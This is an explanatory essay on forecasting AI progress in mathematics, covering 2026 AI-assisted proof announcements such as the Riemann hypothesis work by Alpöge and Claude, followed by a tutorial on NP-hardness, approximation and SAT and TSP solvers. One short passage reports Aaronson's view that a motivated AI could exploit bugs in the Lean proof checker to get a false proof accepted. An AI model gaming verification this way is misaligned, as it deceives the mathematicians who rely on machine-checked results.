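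On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described ten more results, produced by the model the company later released as GPT-6 Astra. The results came with Lean proofs, but SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that none had been peer reviewed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI had also tried other major problems and failed, but did not disclose how many. The mathematician Terence Tao made this criticism of such announcements in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The number of attempts matters for forecasting because ten successes in 20 attempts would suggest a much higher hazard rate than ten in 2,000.

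The Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, asks whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI said its agents had resolved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, according to Hindustan Times. The same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working in a personal capacity, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted their own papers on how fluid equations can break down under such a force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that in November the two announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

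OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, did come with a count of the problems attempted. OpenAI gave an unnamed model about 4,000 problems, and each published result took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average, according to Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques*. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, and each group had a main result, its consequences and sometimes a second proof. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi reports that all but a few results came from a single prompt. Some results lacked Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of these might have problems. It soon withdrew three manuscripts.

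In September, an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked AI companies to name their models and publish their prompts. OpenAI disclosed its computing costs and the number of problems, but not the model's name, so others could calculate a success rate of about 9% but couldn't test whether it would hold on a different list of problems.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs for which it equals zero) lie on the critical line, where the real part of the input is 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes and the error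 is only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, the error stays small for larger numbers too.

By Alpöge's account, he chose the setting for the argument and Claude supplied the crucial steps. The argument started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which used a technique from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced that technique with a long chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

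Levent Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its mathematical library, certified that the statement and proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that people had run several independent proof checkers, including some written in other programming languages. The certificate covers the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

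Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean have let it accept 0 = 1 as proven, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. He still expects the proof to stand. When he wrote, several AI results without Lean proofs had needed to be retracted, but none with a Lean proof had.

### What forecasters expected

Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s in July, and just before Alpöge's announcement they expected one in about 2035. Many had probably not updated their answers, so up-to-date forecasts might have given a somewhat earlier year. Tao said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed "something beyond current AI", and suggested 2050 as a possible date.

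If a forecaster's median date for a solution is nine years away and they assume a constant hazard rate, the chance of a solution in any given year, if the problem is still open, is about 7%. For a median 24 years away, it is about 3%. As with the Olympiad gold medal, a single surprise can't show that such a forecast was unreasonable.

Understanding AI reports that superforecasters put the chance of another Millennium Prize Problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%. That is well above the historical rate of 1% a year for each problem, which would give five open problems only a 5% chance over a whole year.

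Someone had also asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Bergal's data give 0.06% for 40 days, so Claude's answer was close to the historical rate, as if nothing had changed. In a later review of its mistakes, Claude said the largest was failing to treat the question itself as evidence. People are more likely to ask about a proof within the next 40 days if one may already exist.

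A less specific question got a higher probability. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, a play-money market, gave a 13% chance in December 2025 that this would happen before 2027. By April 2026, before any of the results described above, the probability had risen to 29%. If AI were equally likely to solve each conjecture and the outcomes were independent, 13% would amount to about 0.1% for each. At Hisano and Sornette's rate, by contrast, the probability that someone would settle at least one of the 129 within a year is 72%. The market's probability may have been lower because its users doubted that the solver would be an AI, or that mathematicians would accept the proof.

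Some people predicted the timing correctly. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that a proof would appear by the end of 2026. On 20 July 2026 a writer called Myk posted a story in which the hypothesis is settled on 21 November, the date of the Lean certificate. The bet is better evidence of foresight than the story, because money was at stake and the terms were clear. Myk's story also describes absurd events, such as a refutation of Gödel's theorems in February 2027, and when there are many such stories, one will occasionally match a real date.

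On one real-money market, the estimated chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 then rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Traders put the chance of this happening in the last 37 days of 2026 at 16%. If the daily chance were constant, a 50% chance before 2028 would imply only about 6% for those 37 days, so traders may have suspected that someone already had a proof. thezvi thought they were overreacting, but that 5% had been too low.

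### Did partial results give warning?

AI systems had made progress on the zeta function's zeros before November. In August, Anthropic said that an unreleased version of Claude had increased the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, whereas mathematicians had previously ruled out only a margin that got thinner for larger inputs. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a person who had done this would have won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

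By symmetry, the remaining zeros had to lie between 1/8 and 7/8, but the distance from 7/8 to 1/2 does not measure how much work remained, because an argument that reaches 7/8 may be unable to go any further. Alexander Dunn, a mathematician whose earlier techniques contributed to a related result in the release, said on 22 October that it was "too early to say" whether the new work would help with the full hypothesis. kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* quotes him and warns against treating proof as a progress bar.

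The October release seems to have played a part. The timeline in Alpöge's note begins on 6 October with a "Stepanov determinant", which thezvi attributes to OpenAI's release, and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalised hypothesis. This warning came only 41 days before the proof, and few people could have recognised it. According to The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs*, OpenAI had also released a result on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, that applied only under certain conditions. A forecaster had no reliable way to tell which partial result would lead to a full proof.

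Even a strong warning would not have justified a confident forecast. If the chance of a proof is 1% a year, the chance of one within 45 days is about 0.12%. If the October result made a proof 50 times as likely, the chance would still be only about 6%. When someone at dinner asked whether a proof was still several years away, Aaronson said not to be sure of such things anymore and pointed to the 7/8 result, which was a reasonable reply on this evidence.

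By then the proof existed. Alpöge says that the work came together late on 15 November, but that he couldn't announce it immediately because of an unspecified "constraint". His announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing horrible and rejected a cynical explanation for it. Anyone outside the company making a forecast on 19 November was predicting when someone would announce a discovery, and mathematical evidence was of little use for that.

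### What counts as solved, and by whom?

After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, news reports disagreed about how many Millennium Prize Problems remained open. In October, Boursorama put the number at five, which treats Navier–Stokes as solved. In November, Hindustan Times wrote that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture. A forecast that "AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026" could therefore have come true in September or remained unresolved, depending on who judged it.

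The credit was also disputed. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". A question about whether AI will solve a problem "first" needs rules for same-day results and for people and models that have worked on related arguments.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the answer depends on the criterion. This was the position in early December 2026:

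| Criterion | Met? |
|---|---|
| Someone announces a proof | Yes, on 20 November |
| Independent proof checkers accept it | Yes, by 21 November |
| A journal publishes a full human-readable proof | No |
| People fully understand the proof | No |
| The AI worked without human direction | No, because Alpöge guided it |
| The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its prize | Undecided |

The easiest criterion for resolving a forecasting question is whether someone has announced a solution, but it is also the least reliable and would have produced a false yes in two cases. The Irish Times' *World of maths aflutter over new proof of 160-year-old hypothesis* reported in 2018 that the mathematician Michael Atiyah had presented what he called a simple proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the problem stayed open. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's Kevin Weil falsely claimed that GPT-5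 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems.

Stricter criteria can delay an answer by years. The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. If a journal published the proof in mid-2027, the institute could not consider a prize before mid-2029. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". A forecaster who wants to predict mathematical progress should therefore count a problem as solved once the proof has been checked, and ask about the prize separately.

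Even machine-checked results can be hard to count. In a study that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, an AI system proved or disproved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. Those nine belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled. Some problems had several parts, and the wording of one left unclear which of several definitions of "density" applied. A forecast of "at least five solved problems" would have been right if the question counted all seven problems, but wrong if it counted only the four.

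Human work on the Riemann hypothesis makes it harder to say what AI changed. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a separate proof without AI, and another mathematician announced it hours after Alpöge's. Masullo said the 940-page manuscript was far from ready and had many problems. If it is correct, people might soon have proved the hypothesis without AI. Alpöge's result would still show what Claude could help to do, but it would be weaker evidence that AI had brought the date forward by many years.

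Anthropic's claim on 23 September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system raised similar questions in biology (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Reuters, 2026). A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026). Whether this counts as an AI discovery depends on what people already knew, including findings they had not published. Repeating Anthropic's analysis could not establish that, so anyone judging the claim would need the group's records and its exchanges with Claude.

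### From proofs to experiments

Some people hope that progress in mathematics will carry over to the rest of science. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests such progress could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Understanding AI says they may not work far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

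A computer can check a mathematical proof without a laboratory, an advantage most sciences lack, and checking 17 million lines took about a day. Failed attempts cost little more than the computing they use, so a company can afford to try thousands of problems and keep the few proofs that pass. By contrast, if nine out of ten proposed drugs fail, somebody has to make and test all ten, and the results may still be uncertain.

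Slow experiments also limit how much a project gains from faster reasoning. If experiments take 80% of a project's time, an AI system that did everything else instantly would shorten the project by only 20%. It could save more by choosing better experiments and avoiding unnecessary ones, but success at proving theorems is not direct evidence of that skill. Adamczewski and Bloom make a related point about mathematics, where finding the right question is often harder than answering it. Their benchmark doesn't test that ability because it supplies the questions.

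A record of proved theorems should carry over best to work that a computer can test, such as writing faster programs. For a drug or a new material, a forecaster would need separate estimates of how often AI proposals succeed in experiments and how long those experiments take, neither of which can be inferred from that record.

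## What does a hardness theorem prove, and what does it leave open?

Forecasters who cannot judge a capability from past results sometimes argue that it is mathematically impossible. Suppose someone predicts that an AI system will schedule any airline's crews at the lowest possible cost. A sceptic may reply that crew scheduling is NP-hard, so no system will be able to do this. How much of the sceptic's argument is right depends on exactly what the theorem proves.

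To prove that a problem is NP-hard, mathematicians show that a polynomial-time procedure can convert any instance of any problem in NP into an instance of it with the same answer. They can do this without knowing whether P equals NP. If P does not equal NP, the following is true of every NP-hard problem:

*For every algorithm and every polynomial p, there are infinitely many instances on which the algorithm gives a wrong answer or takes more than p(n) steps.*

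Here n is the length of the instance. The algorithm must fail on infinitely many instances, because if it failed on only a few million, a programmer could store their answers in a list and use the algorithm for everything else. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't rule out quickly solving a fixed, finite set of instances, such as the 400 formulas in the satisfiability question. Some short program prints the right 400 answers, though finding it may be very hard.

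### Where hard instances come from

Computer scientists call the conversion a reduction. Suppose a manager has several posts to fill and a shortlist for each, but some candidates refuse to work together. The problem is to decide whether she can fill every post without a clash. To prove that this problem is NP-hard, it is enough to convert satisfiability into it, because every problem in NP already converts into satisfiability.

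In the earlier formula, (A or not B) and (B or C) and (not A or not C), each bracket becomes a post, and each entry in the bracket becomes a candidate for that post. Two candidates clash if one stands for a variable and the other for its opposite.

| Post | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | not B |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | not A | not C |

The manager can appoint "A", "B" and "not C" without a clash, so the formula is solved when A and B are yes and C is no. The only other team without a clash is "not B", "C" and "not A", which gives the formula's only other solution. If a formula has no solution, its staffing problem has no possible team.

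The conversion is quick. A formula with 400 brackets of three entries gives 1,200 candidates and fewer than 720,000 pairs to check for clashes. A fast method for every staffing problem would therefore give a fast method for every formula.

The staffing problems that this argument shows to be hard are encoded logical formulas. A firm whose clashes come from a few old quarrels may never produce such a problem, and the reduction doesn't show how often firms do. Some practical tasks do lead to hard instances. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) gives the example of formulas that ask for the prime factors of a number made by multiplying two large random primes. If these formulas could be solved quickly, solvers could be used to break widely used encryption. Formulas that describe designed objects such as computer chips tend to contain many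 repeated parts, and solvers can handle a great many of these formulas.

### Being right on every instance

An algorithm that fails on one instance in a billion does not solve the problem in the theorem's sense, though an airline using it might never encounter a failure. Hemaspaandra and Williams review results on how rare such failures can be. If P does not equal NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem can keep the number of its errors at each input length below a polynomial. Keeping it below 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0 would have consequences that most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

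These limits are less restrictive than they sound, because there are so many possible inputs. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, so an algorithm that got a trillion trillion of them wrong would still be right on all but one in 10²⁷⁷.

A program with a tiny error rate can also be useless. Any NP-hard problem stays NP-hard if we add a long row of ones to the end of each instance, so that an instance of 100 bits grows to 10,102. But a program that always answers "no" is wrong on at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰¹⁰² strings of that length, or fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰, because hardly any of those strings end in the right number of ones. The program doesn't help anyone with a real instance to solve. A success rate therefore means little unless we know which instances it covers.

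### Hard on average

Average-case complexity theory makes this explicit by studying a problem together with a distribution, which gives the probability of each instance. Average running time is a natural measure, but it works badly because whether an algorithm counts as fast can depend on the type of machine, as Bogdanov and Trevisan show in *Average-Case Complexity* (2008). Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every string of n bits except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. If all strings are equally likely, the average is about n² + 1. On a different type of machine that needs the square of the number of steps for each string, the average is more than 2ⁿ.

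Leonid Levin's definition avoids this by requiring slower instances to be rarer. The chance that the algorithm needs more than T steps on a random instance of length n must be at most q(n)/T^c, for some polynomial q and some constant c > 0. With q(n) = n² and c = 1, at most 1% of instances of length 100 could need more than a million steps, and at most one in 100,000 could need more than a billion.

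A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan call it a major open question whether P ≠ NP implies that some problem in NP is hard on average. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma proved something weaker in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*. If satisfiability is hard in the worst case even for algorithms that use randomness, then for each fast algorithm there is an efficient way to generate formulas on which it often fails. The formulas may have to differ for each algorithm, so the result doesn't show that any single source of formulas is hard for all of them.

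*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) described five worlds that were all compatible with what mathematicians knew. It illustrated them with a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve. The teacher must be able to show the class a solution afterwards, so he can use only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

| World | What is true there | Can the teacher defeat Gauss? |
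|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly equivalent | No |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Yes, but he may need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Yes, but he can't solve the problem either |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Yes, and he knows the answer |
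| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Yes, and he can agree on the answer with another pupil while Gauss listens |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Public-key cryptography lets two strangers agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap.

Satisfiability is NP-hard in all five worlds, so we can't use its NP-hardness to work out which one we live in. In Heuristica, the sceptic's argument about crew scheduling would nearly always lead to a wrong forecast, since airlines don't search for the hardest schedules they can find. But Impagliazzo added that solving a problem in Heuristica may take time in proportion to how long it took to come up with it. If solving a problem takes twice as long as coming up with it, and each solution leads to the next problem, the total time triples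 with every problem. A chain that starts with one minute of thought would then take about 41 days to get through ten problems. A system could therefore be fast on separate tasks and still be very slow on a project in which each task grows out of the last.

Cryptographers need more than NP-hardness. People pick their keys at random, so a code has to be hard to break for almost every key. If breaking it were NP-hard but only one key in a million led to a hard instance, an attacker could read nearly everyone's messages. The owner of a key also has to know the solution to the instance it creates, and in Pessiland nobody can produce hard instances together with their solutions. Lattice cryptography links average-case to worst-case hardness, but for problems that are probably not NP-hard. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, mainly because nobody had found a fast way to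 factor large numbers, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

### Exact answers and close ones

A schedule that costs 1% more than the cheapest possible one would probably do for an airline. Polynomial-time algorithms can get as close as anyone likes to the best answer for some NP-hard problems, but for others, getting close is as hard as finding the best answer.

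Choosing the most valuable goods a lorry can carry within a weight limit is NP-hard, but an algorithm can quickly find a load whose value is within any chosen fraction ε of the best. Suppose there are n items, each light enough to carry alone, and the most valuable is worth V. The algorithm rounds every value down to a multiple of εV/n, which leaves only about n²/ε possible totals. It then works through the items, records the lightest load for each total, and picks the highest total whose load is within the limit. Rounding loses less than εV/n per item, and so less than εV in all, which is at most a fraction ε of the best load's value because that load is worth at least V. The work takes roughly n³/ε steps, so for 100 items and a loss of at most 1%, a computer doing a billion steps per second would finish in about a tenth of a second.

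MAX-3SAT asks for a true/false assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, where each clause joins three different variables, or their negations, with OR. A random assignment fails a clause only if all three are false, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. On average it therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses, or 875 out of 1,000, and a simple algorithm can guarantee at least that many. Håstad (2001), in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share of 7/8 + ε, for any ε > 0, even on formulas where some assignment satisfies every clause.

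An ordinary reduction can't prove a result like this. It might turn a "no" instance into a formula where some assignment satisfies all but one of a million clauses, and a nearly optimal algorithm could fail to distinguish that formula from a satisfiable one. Håstad needed a reduction that leaves a large gap between the share of clauses that can be satisfied in "yes" instances and the share in "no" instances.

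Such gaps come from the PCP theorem, named after probabilistically checkable proofs. Any proof of a "yes" answer to an NP problem can be rewritten so that a checker has to read only a fixed number of bits, picked at random, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and if the answer is "no", every supposed proof fails with at least some fixed probability. Ordinary proofs lack this property because only one line in a million may be false, and a checker that reads a few random lines would probably miss it.

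The proof can be turned into a formula by making each of its bits a variable and each possible spot check a condition on a few of those variables. The checker tosses so few coins that the number of possible checks is only polynomial. For example, if each check reads three bits, it takes at most eight clauses to express. If at least 10% of the checks also fail whenever the answer is "no", then every assignment fails at least one clause in 80, or 1.25%. An algorithm that always got within 1% of the best assignment would satisfy at least 99% of the clauses when the answer is "yes" and at most 98.75% when it is "no", so it could tell the two cases apart and solve every problem in NP.

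Researchers widened the gap in stages. The first explicit result, in 1993, ruled out guarantees above 98.9%, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. A later result lowered this limit to 96.3%, and Håstad lowered it to 87.5%. It can't go any lower, because a random assignment already achieves 87.5% on average.

Håstad's theorem is also about the worst case, so a system could satisfy 99% of the clauses in every formula its users give it. The limit hardly matters for some formulas. *Approximation of constraint satisfaction problems*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of random formulas with far more clauses than variables. Even the best assignment satisfies barely more than 7/8 of their clauses, so a random assignment is close to optimal.

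A small change to a problem can greatly change how hard it is. Håstad also studied equations that specify whether the sum of three 0/1 variables is odd or even. If some assignment satisfies all the equations, eliminating one variable at a time finds it quickly. If the best assignment satisfies only 99% of them, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find one that satisfies even 51%, unless P = NP.

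The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. If the distances can be arbitrary, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within a fixed multiple of the shortest length, unless P = NP. Ngo (2006), in *Hardness of Approximation*, shows why by setting the distance between two cities to 0 if a road joins them and 1 if none does. If the roads allow a tour, the shortest tour has length 0, so an algorithm that guarantees at most a thousand times the shortest length must also find a tour of length 0. It would therefore decide whether the roads allow a tour, which is NP-hard. If the cities are points on a flat map and the distances are straight lines, polynomial-time algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour.

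| Problem | What a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee | What is impossible if P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| Most valuable load | Within any chosen percentage of the best | Always finding the best |
| Vertex cover (fewest junctions that include an end of every street) | At most twice the minimum | Less than 1.36 times the minimum |
| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 of the clauses | Any fixed share above 7/8 |
| Travelling salesman, arbitrary distances | Nothing | Any fixed multiple of the minimum |

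The sceptic therefore needs to know which kind of problem crew scheduling is, and NP-hardness alone doesn't settle that.

### Growing size

The theorems are asymptotic, which means that they describe how cost grows as instances become arbitrarily large and ignore constant factors. At practical sizes, those factors can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method takes 10³⁰·n steps, which is polynomial, and another takes 2^(n/10), which is exponential:

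| n | 10³⁰·n steps | 2^(n/10) steps | Time for the exponential method at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10³² | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 300 | 3 × 10³² | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 460 | 4.6 × 10³² | 7 × 10¹³ | 20 hours |
| 1,100 | 1.1 × 10³³ | 1.3 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 1,500 | 1.5 × 10³³ | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 5 × 10²⁸ years |

The two methods require the same amount of computation when n/10 = log₂(10³⁰) + log₂ n, which happens just below n = 1,100. Beyond that the polynomial method requires less, but neither method is practical at that size. People would use the exponential method for instances up to about n = 460 and would never use the polynomial one.

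A large exponent can make an algorithm just as impractical as a large constant can. Impagliazzo deliberately set aside whether an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would count as feasible. For n = 2, such an algorithm takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, as many as testing every true/false assignment to 100 variables. Some non-polynomial running times are much more practical. An algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps would need about five hours for n = 100 at a billion steps per second. P ≠ NP does not rule out such an algorithm for satisfiability, which is why some hardness results rely on stronger assumptions such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

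Announcements of faster algorithms need the same caution. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a claimed proof that the best possible exponent for multiplying two n × n matrices is exactly 2.25, compared with 3 for the textbook method. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI had formalised the main claims in Lean, but any practical benefit would depend on how well the method runs on real hardware. If its constant factor were a million times as large as the textbook method's, the method would be faster only for matrices with more than 100 million rows. Google published a new factoring algorithm the next day. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos que afectarían* (2026), Scott Aaronson considered it important in theory but of no practical use for breaking encryption.

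### If P does not equal NP

The sceptic's conclusion also depends on P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (Computational Complexity, June 2026), explains that a proof is so difficult because it has to exclude every possible fast algorithm, including ones that don't search for a solution. His example is a method for finding groups of mutually connected points in a network. It computes a list of numbers from the network and checks whether two numbers at prime-numbered positions in the list are far enough apart. The method doesn't work, but a proof has to exclude it along with infinitely many others.

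One reader objected that Alan Turing's theorem about the halting problem also rules out infinitely many algorithms, yet has a simple proof. Another replied that Turing's theorem rules out algorithms with unlimited time, which is much easier than ruling out only the fast ones. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 23 November concern an algebraic version of the P versus NP question, and Root.cz points out that they don't automatically imply P ≠ NP.

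If P turned out to equal NP, crew scheduling would still be NP-hard but would have a polynomial-time algorithm, though it might be too slow to use. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha said in Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) that almost all cryptography would then be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

Another limit is that P ≠ NP would rule out only deterministic polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems, and many AI systems make random choices. Hemaspaandra and Williams report that most complexity theorists conjecture that deterministic algorithms can solve in polynomial time whatever randomised ones can. If the theorists are right, P ≠ NP would rule out randomised polynomial-time algorithms too, but their conjecture, like P ≠ NP, is unproved.

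### What a forecaster may conclude

If P does not equal NP and crew scheduling is NP-hard, then no AI system will ever have a polynomial-time method guaranteed to find the cheapest schedule for every conceivable airline. But we can't draw direct conclusions about the schedules real airlines need without knowing which kinds of scheduling problems they face and how often.

A forecaster can learn about that distribution by sampling from it. If a system produces good enough schedules for all 300 problems in a random sample from last year's, its failure rate on similar problems is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% failure rate would succeed 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. This calculation is the same whether or not the problem is NP-hard. But NP-hardness is a good reason to repeat the test when the airline adds routes or changes its work rules, because a method without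 a guarantee may do much worse on the new problems.

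## Why do heuristics often succeed on NP-hard problems, and where do they fail?

Chip makers and airlines solve large instances of NP-hard problems every day, using programs that have no useful worst-case guarantee. The same programs fail on some other instances with only a few hundred variables, so size alone is a poor guide to whether they will solve an instance.

Some programs for NP-hard problems are pure heuristics and may return a wrong or suboptimal answer. Others always give the right answer if they finish, but they aren't guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time. Most modern satisfiability solvers are of this second kind and use heuristics only to choose where to search.

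### How a SAT solver works

The leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. Suppose that a long formula includes these three clauses:

(not A or not C or D)
(not A or not D or E)
(not C or not D or not E)

1. The solver guesses that A is yes, then that B is yes, then that C is yes. B appears only in other clauses.
2. The first clause can now be true only if D is yes, so the solver sets D to yes. The second clause then forces E to be yes.
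3. The third clause is now false, which is a conflict.
4. The solver traces the conflict back. E followed from A and D, and D followed from A and C, so A and C can't both be yes. It adds this fact to the formula as a new clause, (not A or not C).
5. B had nothing to do with the conflict. The solver goes back to the point just after it guessed A, drops the guess about B, and uses the new clause to set C to no.

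A simpler program would undo only the last guess, and after changing B it could run into the same conflict again. The new clause prevents this and excludes a quarter of all assignments, however many variables the formula has. Solvers repeat the cycle many thousands of times a second, preferring to guess variables that took part in recent conflicts. They periodically restart from the first guess but keep the most useful added clauses.

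Solvers of this kind regularly handle formulas from hardware and software testing with more than a million variables, but a much smaller formula can take far more work. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to study whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. This is possible for n up to 7,824 but not for 7,825. The simplified formula for 7,825 had fewer than 4,000 variables, but the computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof filled almost 200 terabytes.

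### Tours of 80,000 stops

Modern software found the best tour of 383 Korean mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer, according to the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*, although the travelling salesman problem has a reputation for being hopeless at even small sizes. The university's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a Washington Post article claiming that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is roughly right for a program that checks all 21!/2 routes (about 2.6 × 10¹⁹), which would take about 810 years at a billion routes per second. But a method from 1962, which stores the best partial routes in a table, takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps and would need about two seconds at the same speed.

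The tour of 81,998 bars shows how finding a good answer differs from proving that it is the best. Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist at Roskilde University, received the table of walking times in December 2024. His program, LKH, uses local search, which starts with some tour, removes a few links, reconnects the pieces in a different way, and keeps the change if the tour gets shorter. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes what followed:

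| Stage | Length of tour (seconds of walking) | Above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| After one hour | 15,399,990 | 0.09% |
| Next day, after merging 47 tours | 15,386,177 | 0% |
| Three months later | 15,386,177, now proved optimal | 0% |

The proof took about 44 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

It is possible to prove that no shorter tour exists without checking every tour. Every stop in a tour has two links. If the two shortest links at each of 1,000 stops add up to 10 minutes, then no tour can take less than 1,000 × 10 / 2 = 5,000 minutes, dividing by two because each link is counted at both ends. A program called Concorde computes much better bounds with linear programming, a method for finding the best values of quantities subject to linear constraints. Concorde allows a tour to use fractions of links, which makes the problem easy but can produce impossible tours,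 such as two separate loops. It then adds constraints that exclude these without excluding any real tour. When the bound stops rising, it picks a link and splits the problem into tours that use the link and tours that don't.

In the Korean case this produced only 2,121 subproblems. A tour of 49,687 British pubs, solved in 2018, had far fewer stops but needed 557,271 subproblems and about 250 years of processor time. The researchers had changed their strategy for the Korean tour, but they lacked the resources to try the new one on many other instances, so they couldn't rule out luck.

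An even larger instance, from chip design at Bell Laboratories, has 85,900 points. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* gives the shortest length as 142,382,641 units. The computation ended in April 2006 and used about 136 processor years, according to the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*. Few people could repeat it, so Cook, Espinoza and colleagues (2008) published a proof of optimality that a computer can check.

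For still larger problems, researchers accept solutions that are provably close to optimal. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* covers 1,904,711 places, and the best known tour, from October 2025, is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible one. It improved the previous record by 44 metres in a journey of 7.5 million kilometres. The best tour known in June 2003 was only 0.036% longer than today's, so most of the practical progress had been made by then.

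Neither the theorem nor the trend would have helped much in forecasting these results. According to a list from the University of Waterloo, the largest instance solved to optimality grew from 49 cities in 1954 to 67 in 1975. At that growth rate, the record would have been about 106 cities in 2006, but it was 85,900. Extrapolating the growth from 1975 to 2006 would then have produced forecasts that were too high, since the 2006 record still stood in 2022.

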